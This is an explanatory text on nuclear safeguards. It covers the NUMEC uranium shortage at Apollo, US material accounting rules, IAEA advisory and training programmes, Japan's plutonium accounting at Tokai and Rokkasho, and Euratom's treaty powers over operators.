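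Uniform procedures can lead to unequal inspections. INFCIRC/153 has allowed this since the 1970s, because it makes the effectiveness of the state system one of the criteria for routine inspection. At the time, Ungerer thought that relying on national systems would prevent large differences in treatment between Euratom's members and countries with no regional inspectorate.

Differences in wealth may create a more serious inequality. Verification equipment, quality assurance and regular national inspections are expensive, so a rich country can earn lighter inspection more easily than a poor one that is just as honest. Governments also have no overall score for comparing how they are treated. Cooley and Moran reject such a score for cooperation because culture and politics would influence its weights and any ranking could cause immediate controversy. They suggest that the IAEA assess each area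 separately, such as inspectors' access to facilities, and decide whether the state needs advice or practical help with it.

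## Domestic control against theft: the United States and the NUMEC case

A national authority can detect theft of nuclear material, even though it cannot clear its own government of diversion. In an early policy statement that Kikuchi quotes in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (2017), the US government presumed that managers and staff at American nuclear plants would follow national policy, so any diversion would probably be small and carried out by one person or a few. The IAEA cannot presume this about the plants it inspects.

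### What each system has to catch

The hardest adversary for a domestic system is the insider. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) describes this person as someone with authorised access, knowledge of the plant and time to act, who could be a temporary worker or the plant manager. An insider may take a large amount at once or a few grams a week for years, but has to get the material past colleagues and guards, whereas a government can remove it openly by truck and have the records rewritten.

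| | Domestic control | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Insiders and outside thieves | The government, perhaps with the operator's help |
| Amount to detect | Depends on the threat; may be grams | One significant quantity, e.g. 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium |
| Speed | Soon enough to recover the material | Within a month for high-enriched uranium |
| Who responds | Operator, guards and police | IAEA Board of Governors, which can report the state to the UN Security Council |

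The IAEA has no police force, so it tries to warn governments before a weapon exists. A domestic alarm is meant to get the material back, so it has to come quickly, because after a month the thief could be in another country. The IAEA therefore says in its 2015 guide that a plant's accounting system should be able to raise an alarm, start a response and identify what is missing.

Kikuchi argues that each national authority should set the smallest theft a plant must detect, and the longest time detection may take, according to the threats the country faces. He doubts that security clearances and a two-person rule are enough, since terrorists could take an employee's family hostage. He recommends adding near real-time accountancy, in which a plant draws up frequent balances for small process areas and estimates whatever it cannot measure.

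The NUMEC case, the best known in the United States, was awkward for domestic controls against theft because the main suspect was the company's president and the supposed recipient was a foreign government.

### The shortage at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Its founder and president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. The plant turned uranium hexafluoride into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel, and recovered uranium from scrap. The enriched uranium belonged to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry.

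One customer, the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, wanted fuel for a nuclear rocket. It supplied 1,013 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to about 93%, and NUMEC delivered 713 kg as acceptable product. Much of the rest should have been in scrap and waste. But in spring 1965 an AEC inventory found 53 kg missing, a figure the AEC later raised to 61 kg.

In November 1965 the AEC sent a team to work out how much uranium had disappeared since the plant opened in 1957. The Division of Nuclear Materials Management's *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966) reports that the plant had received 14,693 kg of uranium-235, shipped 13,993 kg and still held 522 kg, which left a loss of 178 kg. The team weighed 146 randomly chosen items and found six unexplained discrepancies, fewer than the 12 its sampling plan allowed. Weighing errors were therefore unlikely to explain the shortage, although much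 of the stock was mixed residue that nobody could sample accurately.

The team attributed 84.2 kg of the loss to known causes. It estimated that 58 kg had left in liquid waste, 14 kg through exhaust stacks and 5 kg on clothing and shoes. About 3 kg had been lost in a fire, and the rest was in contaminated soil and stored waste. Some of these figures were rough; NUMEC had no data on its laundry, for instance, so the team used a loss rate from another plant. The other 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, remained unaccounted for.

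### A presumption of honesty

The AEC had supervised NUMEC's losses lightly because the company had to pay for them. According to *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980), in October 1964 the AEC also dropped its contractual security requirements for unclassified weapon-usable material if the licensee was financially responsible for losses. The change may not have weakened security at Apollo, since a 1966 inspection found that the plant still met the old requirements.

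Those requirements also had a gap, because they did not cover removal by an authorised person such as a company president. For the largest quantities in use, they called for conditions in which "unauthorized persons could not remove, undetected" a strategic amount.

Financial liability gave companies a reason to prevent careless losses, but it was a poor defence against a buyer who wanted a bomb. The AEC valued the 61 kg missing from the rocket contract at $736,600, or about $12,000 per kilogram. At that rate, a significant quantity cost roughly $300,000, which would have been a low price for a government that could not buy the material openly.

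The AEC did not independently check NUMEC's shipments either. The company had sent enriched uranium abroad under 28 contracts. AEC staff reviewed the shipper's controls and compared its paperwork with the receiver's. The survey team acknowledged that this method depended largely on the integrity of the shipper and the receiver.

In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility", according to minutes described by Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*, a guide to 42 government documents. The staff warned that the system might therefore miss a systematic diversion if a shipper colluded with a foreign government. On the same day, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. The FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent,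 but did not ask about the missing uranium.

### How much was missing

Later figures come from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975; and the Department of Energy (DOE). All amounts below are of uranium-235.

| Period covered | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to October 1965 | 178 kg lost: 84.2 kg attributed to known causes, 93.8 kg unexplained | AEC, 1966 |
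| To December 1966 | About 260 kg lost | GAO, 1967, using NUMEC's records |
| To the end of 1968 | 269 kg lost | DOE, 2001 |
| To the end of processing in 1978 | 463 kg lost, before clean-up | NRC, 1982 |
| After clean-up | 95 kg recovered and about 31 kg in walls and floors, leaving 337 kg | NRC, 1982 |
| Whole life of the plant | 345 kg lost | DOE, 2001 |

The later totals appear to continue the 178 kg series and to include uranium discharged through the plant's drains and stacks. Comparing 93.8 kg with 337 kg therefore exaggerates how much the unexplained part grew. NUMEC ran the plant only until the early 1970s, and some of the losses occurred under its successor, Babcock & Wilcox.

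The reported loss rose by about 82 kg in the 14 months after the AEC survey, but by only 9 kg in the following two years. New theft is unlikely to explain the jump, because AEC inspectors were watching the scrap operation for part of that period. More probably, NUMEC was processing old scrap that held less uranium than its books recorded. That discrepancy could have come from bad measurement, or from a thief who had taken good material earlier and overstated the uranium in the scrap to hide the loss.

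### The case for diversion

Israel was secretly developing nuclear weapons at Dimona in the 1960s, and NUMEC had close links with the country. NUMEC and the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission jointly owned a company, and Shapiro often met Israeli officials, some of them intelligence officers. In September 1968 four Israelis with intelligence connections visited Apollo. NUMEC reported that they discussed plutonium-powered generators. The visit made the FBI more suspicious, but it took place three years after the AEC found the shortage, so it can't explain how the uranium disappeared.

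The strongest physical evidence comes from near Dimona, where the CIA reportedly detected traces of American high-enriched uranium in about 1968. According to Mattson, the traces were enriched to 97.7%. Only the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, made uranium of this kind. All of it went into fuel for US naval reactors, and NUMEC processed some of that fuel. The high-enriched uranium that the United States had legally supplied to Israel was 93% enriched, so if the 97.7% figure is right, the traces did not come from legal exports.

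But the CIA has not released the measurements. The evidence for Portsmouth uranium in Mattson's collection is Seaborg's note of a 1978 conversation, which gives no enrichment level and mentions legal sales as a possible source. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that investigators had acknowledged finding no meaningful correlation between the traces and NUMEC's uranium, a claim that Mattson rejects. Even a confirmed match would point to the naval fuel programme without showing which plant the uranium had left, or in what quantity. It also could not explain the 61 kg missing from the rocket contract, because that uranium was only about 93% enriched.

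In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in spring 1965 he had seen workers loading canisters of the type used for high-enriched uranium onto a truck while Shapiro paced the dock. He said that the shipping order gave Israel as the destination and that a manager later threatened to fire him if he talked. This is the only direct account of a diversion in Mattson's collection, but the man came forward 15 years later, after losing his job at the plant. His date also fits poorly with a 1972 CIA memo, reported by Courthouse News, in which the agency identified three weeks during a strike in January 1964 as the most likely time for a diversion or its concealment.

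CIA officials told the NRC in 1978 that they had "no hard evidence" but considered a diversion "a likely possibility". Mattson finds the case strong but not incontrovertible. He and Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner in the 1970s, wrote in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014) that the evidence available by 2010 had persuaded them that Israel stole uranium from the plant. Shapiro denied any diversion until his death in 2016, and prosecutors never charged him.

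### The case for process loss

NUMEC argued that its process had lost more uranium than anyone had realised. To save time and cleaning, it ran scrap from different contracts through the recovery line one after another, then divided the recovered uranium among them using a formula that assumed an average loss of 1.5%. When NUMEC later processed two large batches separately, it lost 6.1% of one and about 3% of the other. It concluded that it had credited other customers with uranium that belonged to the rocket contract, and had therefore charged their losses to that contract.

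The AEC team thought this very likely. It is a good explanation for the shortage on the rocket contract, but moving uranium between contracts cannot change the plant-wide loss of 178 kg. NUMEC could explain that loss only if uranium had left the plant unmeasured or was hidden inside it.

Some of the missing material had probably escaped unmeasured in liquid waste and through the stacks. Staff sampled the liquid waste from a point above the bottom of the tank, and the AEC team thought that this could have missed another 15 kg. The team also considered its estimate of stack losses a minimum, because nobody had surveyed some stacks when losses were likely to be high. The total loss was 1.2% of receipts. Comparable plants reported less, but the team did not find the difference surprising given NUMEC's circumstances.

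The clean-up after 1978 provided better evidence that the uranium could have stayed in the Apollo plant. Babcock & Wilcox recovered 95 kg and measured about 31 kg more in the walls and floors. The total, about 126 kg, is more than the whole unexplained amount in 1965. But nobody can tell how much of it was already there in 1965, and 337 kg was still missing after the clean-up.

The missing uranium could also be in the waste dump. Thomas, in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (2017), suggested that digging up the dump might be the only way to find out. NUMEC had reopened its 1962 and 1963 burial pits in 1965, and the AEC team estimated that the waste and soil from them contained only about 8 kg. NUMEC had also buried waste in 1961, but it did not excavate that pit.

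Charles Keller, who oversaw the plant's uranium accounts from the AEC's Oak Ridge office, thought that sloppy operations had probably caused most of the loss. He doubted that anyone could have removed 50 kg without a great deal of collusion, although NRC staff later concluded that removal would have been relatively easy. Keller also told the FBI that if he wanted to steal uranium, he would choose a plant run this carelessly. The poor records therefore make an innocent loss more plausible, but they would also have helped a thief.

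### Why the accounts could not decide

The material balance showed a warning sign. For NUMEC's receipts up to 1965, the 0.3% uncertainty expected of a uranium fuel plant implies a standard deviation of about 44 kg if the same bias recurred every year, or about 16 kg if the errors were independent across eight similar years. The unexplained 93.8 kg was between two and six standard deviations from zero. Ordinary measurement error would rarely produce such a figure at a well-run plant, but NUMEC was not well run.

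The balance could not identify the cause of a loss, because a kilogram poured down the drain reduces the inventory by the same amount as a stolen kilogram. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Congress in 1977 that there was no statistical way to distinguish process losses from diversion.

Better accounts would have helped investigators narrow the possibilities. NUMEC generally recorded losses only when it closed a contract, and then entered the amount it had estimated in its bid rather than a measured one. McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues note in *Inquiry into Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (1978) that the GAO could not determine from the company's records when or how the losses had occurred. With monthly balances for each process area, investigators could have seen whether uranium had disappeared steadily or all at once,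 and compared the dates with truck movements. Even then, a thief who took small amounts over a long period could have made the theft look like ordinary processing losses.

The AEC team learned that supervisors had accidentally destroyed many production records while cleaning up during the strike of January and February 1964. The CIA memo instead describes a fire that January in the room that held the shipping records. The two accounts may describe separate events, since they concern different types of record. Either way, investigators lost evidence from the period that the CIA found most suspicious.

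To settle the matter, investigators would have needed evidence from outside the accounts, such as results from exit searches, radiation detectors at the doors, or independent measurements of each shipment before it left. The FBI opened a broader investigation of Shapiro only in 1968, at the CIA's request, and ended it in 1969. The attorney general ordered a criminal investigation in 1976, by which time any crucial shipments would have been more than a decade old. A secret GAO review in 1978 did not settle the question, and the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) concluded that the review only highlighted the mystery.

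The agencies also needed different levels of proof. A CIA official told a senator in 1977 that his agency wanted to clarify an intelligence estimate, whereas the FBI wanted evidence it could use in a criminal case. An international inspectorate such as the IAEA would have needed less proof than either, because it can report that nuclear material is unaccounted for without naming a thief or a buyer.

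### From presuming honesty to assuming theft

The AEC team's 1966 recommendations to NUMEC were basic. The team told the company to keep a general ledger, number its containers, document every transfer between material balance areas and take a plant-wide inventory at least once a year. It also wanted regular reports to management that explained losses by job.

Bigger changes came in the 1970s. Congress split the AEC in 1975, giving its regulatory work to the NRC and most of the rest to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which soon became part of the DOE. In January 1976 the NRC began a special review of safeguards at licensed plants. A joint ERDA-NRC task force then proposed site-specific improvements for the plants that held significant amounts of high-enriched uranium or plutonium. In August 1977 the government published its inventory differences, the American term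 for MUF. According to GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978), the figures did not match those the government had formally given to Congress.

That summer Lee Gossick, the most senior NRC official below the commissioners, told Congress that the agency had no evidence that anyone had stolen a significant amount of nuclear material. A congressman asked whether he also lacked evidence that nobody had stolen the 94 kg. Gossick answered that the NRC relied on physical security as well as accounting. Gilinsky then wrote to Congress that the "no evidence" statement did not represent his view.

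The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, defended Gossick's honesty but thought "no conclusive evidence" described the Apollo case better. He added that for regulatory purposes the NRC had to assume a diversion could have occurred there and design its requirements accordingly. This reversed the AEC's presumption of honesty. Under Hendrie's approach, a regulator needs to know only that its rules would not have prevented or revealed a theft, even if it cannot establish what happened at Apollo.

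In the 1980s the NRC wrote this approach into its Part 74 accounting rules for plants with large amounts of weapon-usable material. The agency's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* guidance covers these rules. For the most attractive material, the rules required a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, the sudden loss of 5 kg of uranium-235 from a process. The IAEA's goal for high-enriched uranium is to detect the loss of five times as much material within a month.

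Government plants did not necessarily protect material better than private ones. In 1980 the GAO reported that safeguards at federal reprocessing plants could not assure timely detection of diversion, and that someone could take enough material for a weapon without being noticed.

### The present American system

The NRC regulates commercial plants, mainly through Part 74, while the DOE sets the rules for its own sites in Order 474.2A. Both require stricter control for larger quantities and more attractive materials. The DOE's list of accountable materials is longer and includes tritium and enriched lithium. Because the DOE owns most of the government's nuclear material and also writes the rules for it, its oversight is less functionally independent than that of commercial plants, which a separate agency regulates.

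Both sets of facilities report to one national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). The database processes more than half a million records a year, according to Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree in *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*. The DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration runs NMMSS, and the NRC contributes money and technical support. Analysts check incoming data for errors, ask sites about discrepancies and periodically reconcile each site's book inventory with its physical inventory.

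The database also tracks government-owned material by project number, even at private plants. At NUMEC, such a system might have revealed much sooner that uranium was moving between contracts. The analysts, though, work with figures that the sites supply. They can find an incorrect code or a mismatch between two entries, but detecting that an operator took its waste samples from the wrong part of the tank requires an inspector at the plant.

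NMMSS also produces the reports that the United States sends to the IAEA. Rubenstone and colleagues report that, under the country's voluntary offer, the IAEA has selected four commercial sites for limited safeguards and applies full safeguards at one government facility, which stores material that the United States no longer needs for defence.

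## How effective national systems are, from small states to Japan

The failures at Apollo are well known because Congress and its auditors investigated them and published much of what they found. Few other countries have examined their nuclear accounts so publicly. The IAEA judges their systems instead, partly by "technical effectiveness", a term INFCIRC/153 uses without giving a method for scoring it.

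### Measuring technical effectiveness

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) lists four areas in which some safeguards authorities cause the agency difficulty: supplying information, giving inspectors access, the technical effectiveness of the state system, and cooperation and logistical support. A technically capable state may still be unwilling to cooperate. Iran can run enrichment plants and account for their uranium, but in 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, which seriously affected the agency's work at those plants.

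The IAEA attributes the difficulties to some states having no accounting system, although their agreements require one, and to authorities elsewhere lacking legal powers, independence from operators, money or technical skill. The available evidence differs for each element of a good system, and all of it has gaps.

| Element | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Laws, licences, penalties imposed | Powers that officials never use |
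| Staff | Numbers, training, budget | Dependence on one experienced person |
| Independence from operators | Who appoints, pays and supervises the inspectors | Informal pressure |
| Measurement quality | Comparison of operators' results with inspectors' | An error common to both |
| Reports | Dates of arrival, corrections, agreement with inspections | Punctual copies of wrong figures |

Measurement quality is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose IAEA inspectors weigh 13 drums at the fuel plant described earlier and find, on average, 50 g more uranium in each than the operator recorded. If the differences scatter by about 100 g, the average has an uncertainty of about 28 g, so the result could still be chance. With 52 drums, the uncertainty would fall to 14 g, and the same 50 g difference would point to a faulty scale. An error of 50 g per drum would total 21 kg over the plant's 415 drums,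 enough to explain its entire MUF.

The IAEA routinely evaluates the material balance of every plant that handles more than one significant quantity in bulk form, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). It also keeps a questionnaire on each state, which helps its staff assess the state authority's performance and decide where to offer help.

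But most states have no such plant. In June 2025, 183 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and 99 of them also had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most detailed safeguards procedures for a country with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA can learn almost nothing about these countries from measurement statistics. An effective system there depends on an official who knows which hospital or mining company holds uranium, can make it report an import, and answers when the IAEA writes.

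### How an advisory mission works

A government that wants an outside opinion on its system can request a mission from the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS), which the agency set up in 2004. SSAC is the official abbreviation for a state system. Any state with a safeguards agreement can apply, even one with no significant nuclear activities. In its guidelines for these missions, the IAEA (2021) advises governments to apply a year ahead.

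Six to nine months before the mission, its leader and coordinator usually visit the country for two or three days to settle which subjects and sites the team will cover. The government then assesses its own system against IAEA guidance. It has to describe how it meets each condition, name the gaps, and explain what it is doing to close them, including the budget and staff it has committed. The team should receive this material at least two months before it arrives.

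The team has perhaps four to seven members, drawn from the IAEA's staff and from other countries. One is typically a safeguards inspector from a section that does not inspect the host country. The mission lasts three to seven working days. Its members read laws and procedures, interview officials and operators, and watch people do the work. They may find, for instance, that the law requires a prompt report of every shipment but the plant's staff hold the forms until the end of the month.

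At the national level, the review covers:

- the legal framework
- accounting and reporting, from the boundaries of material balance areas to measurement control
- export and import controls
- the authority's information system
- national inspections and help for IAEA inspectors
- money, recruitment and training

A separate module covers practice at nuclear facilities and at other places that hold nuclear material.

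The team presents its findings at a final meeting and sends a draft report about a month later. The authority may correct facts but cannot negotiate changes to the recommendations at this stage. Recommendations must be based on a safeguards agreement or one of the main IAEA guidance documents, while suggestions can draw on the reviewers' experience. The final report is due within three months of the mission and includes an action plan with agreed dates. The IAEA's training section tracks the plan, ideally reviewing it once a year, and the state can ask for a follow-up mission two to four years after the first.

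The drafting rule gives the reviewers some protection against a government that dislikes their advice, but the government still has a great deal of control. It decides whether to invite the team, agrees the team's membership and the scope of the review, and selects the organisations the team will evaluate. It also decides whether anyone outside the small group of recipients may read the report. The IAEA says that a mission "is not a safeguards inspection". The reviewers cannot force a host to follow a recommendation to give its authority more independence.

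A government may still have reasons to act, since the recommendations can help an underfunded authority persuade the finance ministry to give it more money, and a better system can reduce the IAEA's need to inspect. These incentives work best on governments that already want to improve. A government with something to hide, or no interest in the subject, probably won't apply.

### Training programmes and their results

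Advice is of limited use to an authority that has no staff to carry it out. The IAEA's Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative (COMPASS) works with a few states at a time in areas such as regulations, staff training and practice inspections. Its two-year pilot ended in 2023 after 96 activities in seven states. Other governments helped with 28 of the activities.

In January 2024 the IAEA began a regular programme cycle with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. By June 2025 the programme had 18 partners, including Russia, the United States and the European Commission. It had delivered 20 activities in the previous 12 months, including two joint reviews of safeguards regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. The IAEA had completed the cycle by November 2026, according to Xinhua.

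The pilot and the regular cycle together reached 11 states. Advisory missions have also been rare. The IAEA carried out 24 in 23 countries between 2004 and October 2021, fewer than two a year, and in the year to June 2025 it carried out two, in Bolivia and Cameroon. Its general training reached far more countries that year, with more than 358 participants from 147 states, and over 3,100 new users registered on its online learning platform.

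Those figures measure activity. Judging whether the help works would require knowing whether reports from the 11 states now arrive sooner and need fewer corrections, and the IAEA's statement for 2023 does not include this information. It says that "some States" still have no accounting system but does not name them or give their number, nor does it count late or missing reports. It does say that the agency had to spend extra money and effort because of problems with national authorities, but was still able to draw its safeguards conclusions.

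The original small quantities protocol, from 1974, suspended the state's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to check it. The Board of Governors replaced that text in 2005, but each state had to agree to the change, and for years the IAEA could only urge states to accept it. In its statement for 2023, the agency announced that it would stop drawing safeguards conclusions for states that kept the old version.

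| Date | States with the original protocol in operation |
|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 22 |
| End of 2023 | 21 |
| June 2025 | 13 |

The number fell by one in 2023 and by eight in the next 18 months. The timing suggests that losing the IAEA's conclusions influenced governments more than encouragement had, though some may have been preparing to change anyway. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol, while Mongolia, Oman and Zambia were among those that adopted the newer text. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) and the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged the remaining states to act and noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusions for them.

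### Bolivia builds a system

An old protocol can matter even in a country with hardly any nuclear material, such as Bolivia. In 2021 the Russian state company Rosatom began building a small research reactor at El Alto, near La Paz. The Bolivian Nuclear Energy Agency runs the project, and a separate regulator for electricity and nuclear technology supervises it, so on paper the operator does not check itself.

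At the end of 2023 Bolivia still had the original small quantities protocol, so the IAEA could not require an initial report on the country's nuclear material or early design information about a new facility. Early design information is especially useful while a reactor is under construction, because inspectors can ask for a camera mounting or a sealing point before the concrete sets. Bolivia also had an Additional Protocol in force, which gave the agency some other information and access. Bolivia could not adopt the newer small quantities protocol, which is unavailable to states with a planned facility. The proper remedy was to rescind the original protocol and accept the full procedures.

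Bolivia joined COMPASS in January 2024 and received an advisory mission within the following 18 months. That order made sense for a country about to run its first reactor, which will need people who can account for the fuel and report on it to the IAEA for decades. But the accounting should be easy, because staff can count a small number of fuel assemblies. Accounting is harder at plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, and Japan has more experience with such plants than any other state without nuclear weapons.

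### Japan asks for Euratom's terms

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but ratified it only in June 1976, partly for fear of commercial disadvantage. West German companies would have Euratom's inspectors between them and the IAEA, while Japanese companies might face heavier inspection by the IAEA alone. Japan's government therefore insisted on terms no less favourable than Euratom's.

Japan's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force in December 1977, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/255. A protocol to the agreement promises Japan treatment as favourable as Euratom's, on condition that Japan's own system reaches an equivalent level of functional independence and technical effectiveness. Japan had to build a national inspectorate to meet that condition. The protocol also provides for coordinated inspections, in which IAEA inspectors can do part of their work by observing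 their Japanese counterparts.

Japan met the technical part of this condition more convincingly than the part about independence. For decades the government's Science and Technology Agency, which promoted nuclear research, ran the state system. It also supervised the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), the state-owned company that operated the plutonium plants at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. The education and science ministry took over both roles in 2001. The plants had their own managers, but the part of government that checked the plutonium programme's accounts also had a stake in its success.

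That changed after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) as an independent commission in 2012, and it took over safeguards from the ministry in April 2013. The NRA sets the rules, deals with the IAEA and is responsible for national inspections. The Nuclear Material Control Center, a specialised body founded in 1972, does much of the practical work for the NRA. It processes accounting data, carries out inspections and analyses samples. The centre has offices at Tokai and at Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island, close to the plants that need the most attention.

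### Joint inspections and the Rokkasho laboratory

In a joint inspection, Japanese and IAEA inspectors go to the plant together. The operator gives them one inventory list and has to open each selected container only once. Both teams may use the same reading from a neutron counter, but each evaluates the data separately and reaches its own conclusion. The operator loses less production time than it would with separate inspections.

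The IAEA and national or regional inspectorates can also share cameras and detectors. In the year to June 2025, national and regional authorities supplied the IAEA with surveillance cameras and other hardware for joint-use equipment, as well as software for reviewing the data. The IAEA can authenticate the data independently by putting its own seals on the equipment and using digital signatures on the recordings.

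Sharing has gone furthest at Rokkasho, where Japan has built a commercial reprocessing plant. At full capacity the plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. With the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA expects of reprocessing plants, the standard deviation of an annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A monthly balance would cover about 670 kg, with a standard deviation of roughly 7 kg, but frequent balances are useful only if the laboratory results arrive in time.

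The IAEA and Japan therefore jointly operate a laboratory on the site, where analysts measure the amount and isotopic composition of the plutonium in solution samples from the process tanks. Without it, inspectors would have to ship radioactive samples to Austria and wait much longer for the results.

The IAEA can send duplicate samples to its own laboratory near Vienna to guard against errors in the shared laboratory, such as a contaminated reference solution. It also runs regular comparison exercises in which different laboratories analyse the same kind of material. These checks cost far less than building a second laboratory at Rokkasho.

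Japan has also gained lighter inspection by means other than joint work. It brought an Additional Protocol into force in 1999, and in 2004 the IAEA drew its first broader conclusion for the country. The agency then introduced integrated safeguards there, which allowed fewer routine inspections, some of them at short notice. The IAEA justifies such reductions by greater assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A good national inspectorate helps the IAEA reach that judgement, but the reductions do not require the agency to accept the inspectorate's findings in place of its own.

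### Plutonium stuck in the Tokai fuel plant

Two cases at Tokai tested the technical side of the Japanese system. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which PNC opened in 1988, made mixed-oxide fuel (plutonium and uranium oxides) for Japan's experimental fast reactors. Machines handled the oxide powder inside glove boxes, sealed cabinets that keep plutonium away from workers. Some of the powder stuck to the machines and the insides of the boxes, forming what nuclear engineers call hold-up.

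In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group that campaigned against the use of plutonium, revealed that about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up in this way. PNC replied that the plutonium was not missing, because it was inside the plant and the company had recorded it as hold-up. IAEA inspectors already knew about the problem.

The dispute was about an estimate. Staff could not weigh powder stuck inside a machine, so they measured the neutrons coming through the glove box wall and calculated how much plutonium would produce them. The result depends on where the powder lies and what surrounds it. If the 70 kg estimate was accurate to within 15%, the uncertainty was more than 10 kg, which exceeds a significant quantity. Someone could have removed enough plutonium for a bomb while the estimate still appeared to agree with the accounting records.

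The remedy was to remove the plutonium, so PNC stopped production, dismantled and cleaned equipment, and recovered the powder. By November 1996 it had reduced the unresolved amount to less than 10 kg, at a reported cost of about $100 million. More inspectors would not have helped much, because they would have faced the same physical difficulty from outside the glove box.

The recovery is strong evidence that most of the plutonium was where PNC said it was. The remaining uncertainty was still roughly one significant quantity, so the clean-up could not prove that every kilogram had stayed in the plant. The case also casts doubt on the state system's judgement. A regulator less closely tied to the plutonium programme might have ordered a clean-out when hold-up reached 10 or 20 kg, before an outside group made the matter public.

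Designers can do much to prevent hold-up by choosing smooth surfaces and leaving room for detectors. Japan is now building a much larger mixed-oxide fuel plant at Rokkasho, and in 2024 it told the IAEA that it expected to complete the main process building by March 2028. The IAEA plans to rely heavily on unattended instruments there. By mid-2025 it had four glove box systems ready to ship. They are designed to measure the fuel material in its various physical forms throughout the process and show whether part of an item is missing.

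### The shortfall at the Tokai reprocessing plant

The older reprocessing plant at Tokai started up in 1977 and dissolved spent reactor fuel to recover its plutonium. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that, over 25 years, the plant had obtained 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel should have contained. The shortfall was about 3% of a total of some 6.9 tonnes, and averaged just over 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year.

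The starting figure was calculated rather than measured. When a spent fuel assembly leaves a reactor, the operator calculates its plutonium content from the original fuel and the energy the assembly has produced, and the result can be wrong by several per cent. The reprocessing plant can measure the plutonium properly only after it has chopped up the fuel and dissolved it in acid. Much of the shortfall was therefore a shipper/receiver difference.

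In April 2003 the government published a fuller explanation:

| Where the plutonium went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Liquid high-level waste | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay into americium | 29 kg |
| Pieces of metal fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Not attributed to a specific loss | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

About 5% of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 each year, so fuel that waits in a storage pond contains less plutonium than it did when it left the reactor. The waste is harder to account for. As at Apollo, a plant had sent out far more material in its waste than its accounts had allowed for, and specialists had to reconstruct the amount later.

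The Japanese government attributed the last 59 kg to errors in the reactor calculations. This is plausible, since 59 kg is less than 1% of the total, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. A constant 1% bias in the plant's own measurements would alone produce a discrepancy of 69 kg. If these 1% errors were instead random from year to year, the standard deviation over 25 similar years would be only about 14 kg. Chance errors in the plant's measurements would then be very unlikely to explain the 59 kg, and the cause would have to be errors in the reactor figures or another constant bias.

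Japan's investigators attributed 71% of the shortfall to specific causes, compared with the 47% of NUMEC's losses that the American team could explain in 1965. They had better records, and the IAEA had inspected the plant since it opened. The IAEA said it had found no sign of diversion. It could not have concluded this from the material balance alone, but it also had evidence from its inspectors, cameras and seals, which could show whether anyone had taken plutonium out of the building.

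## Euratom's powers over nuclear operators and their use at Sellafield

Japan had to match Euratom's independence and technical effectiveness to get the same treatment from the IAEA, but no national inspectorate can have Euratom's legal position. In March 1957, Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), to which all EU members now belong. The European Commission, the EU's executive, carries out Euratom's safeguards. It makes the accounting rules, takes reports directly from operators, sends its own inspectors and can punish companies that break the rules. In a pool of state systems, each government would still supervise its own companies and a joint office would only combine the results.

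### Chapter VII of the treaty

The safeguards powers are in Articles 77 to 84.

| Article | Power or duty |
|---|---|
| 77 | The Commission must satisfy itself that users keep nuclear material to the uses they have declared, and that they respect supply rules and Euratom's safeguards agreements with outsiders |
| 78 | Operators must declare the basic technical characteristics of their plants, and the Commission must approve the methods they use to process irradiated material chemically |
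| 79 | Operators must keep accounting records and produce them on request, including for transport |
| 80 | The Commission may make operators deposit surplus plutonium and similar material in supervised stores |
| 81 | Commission inspectors have access to places, data and people |
| 82 | Inspectors report breaches, and the Commission can direct a government to end them and take it to court if it does not |
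| 83 | The Commission can impose sanctions on operators |
| 84 | Safeguards apply whatever the intended use, except to material in military processing or military stores |

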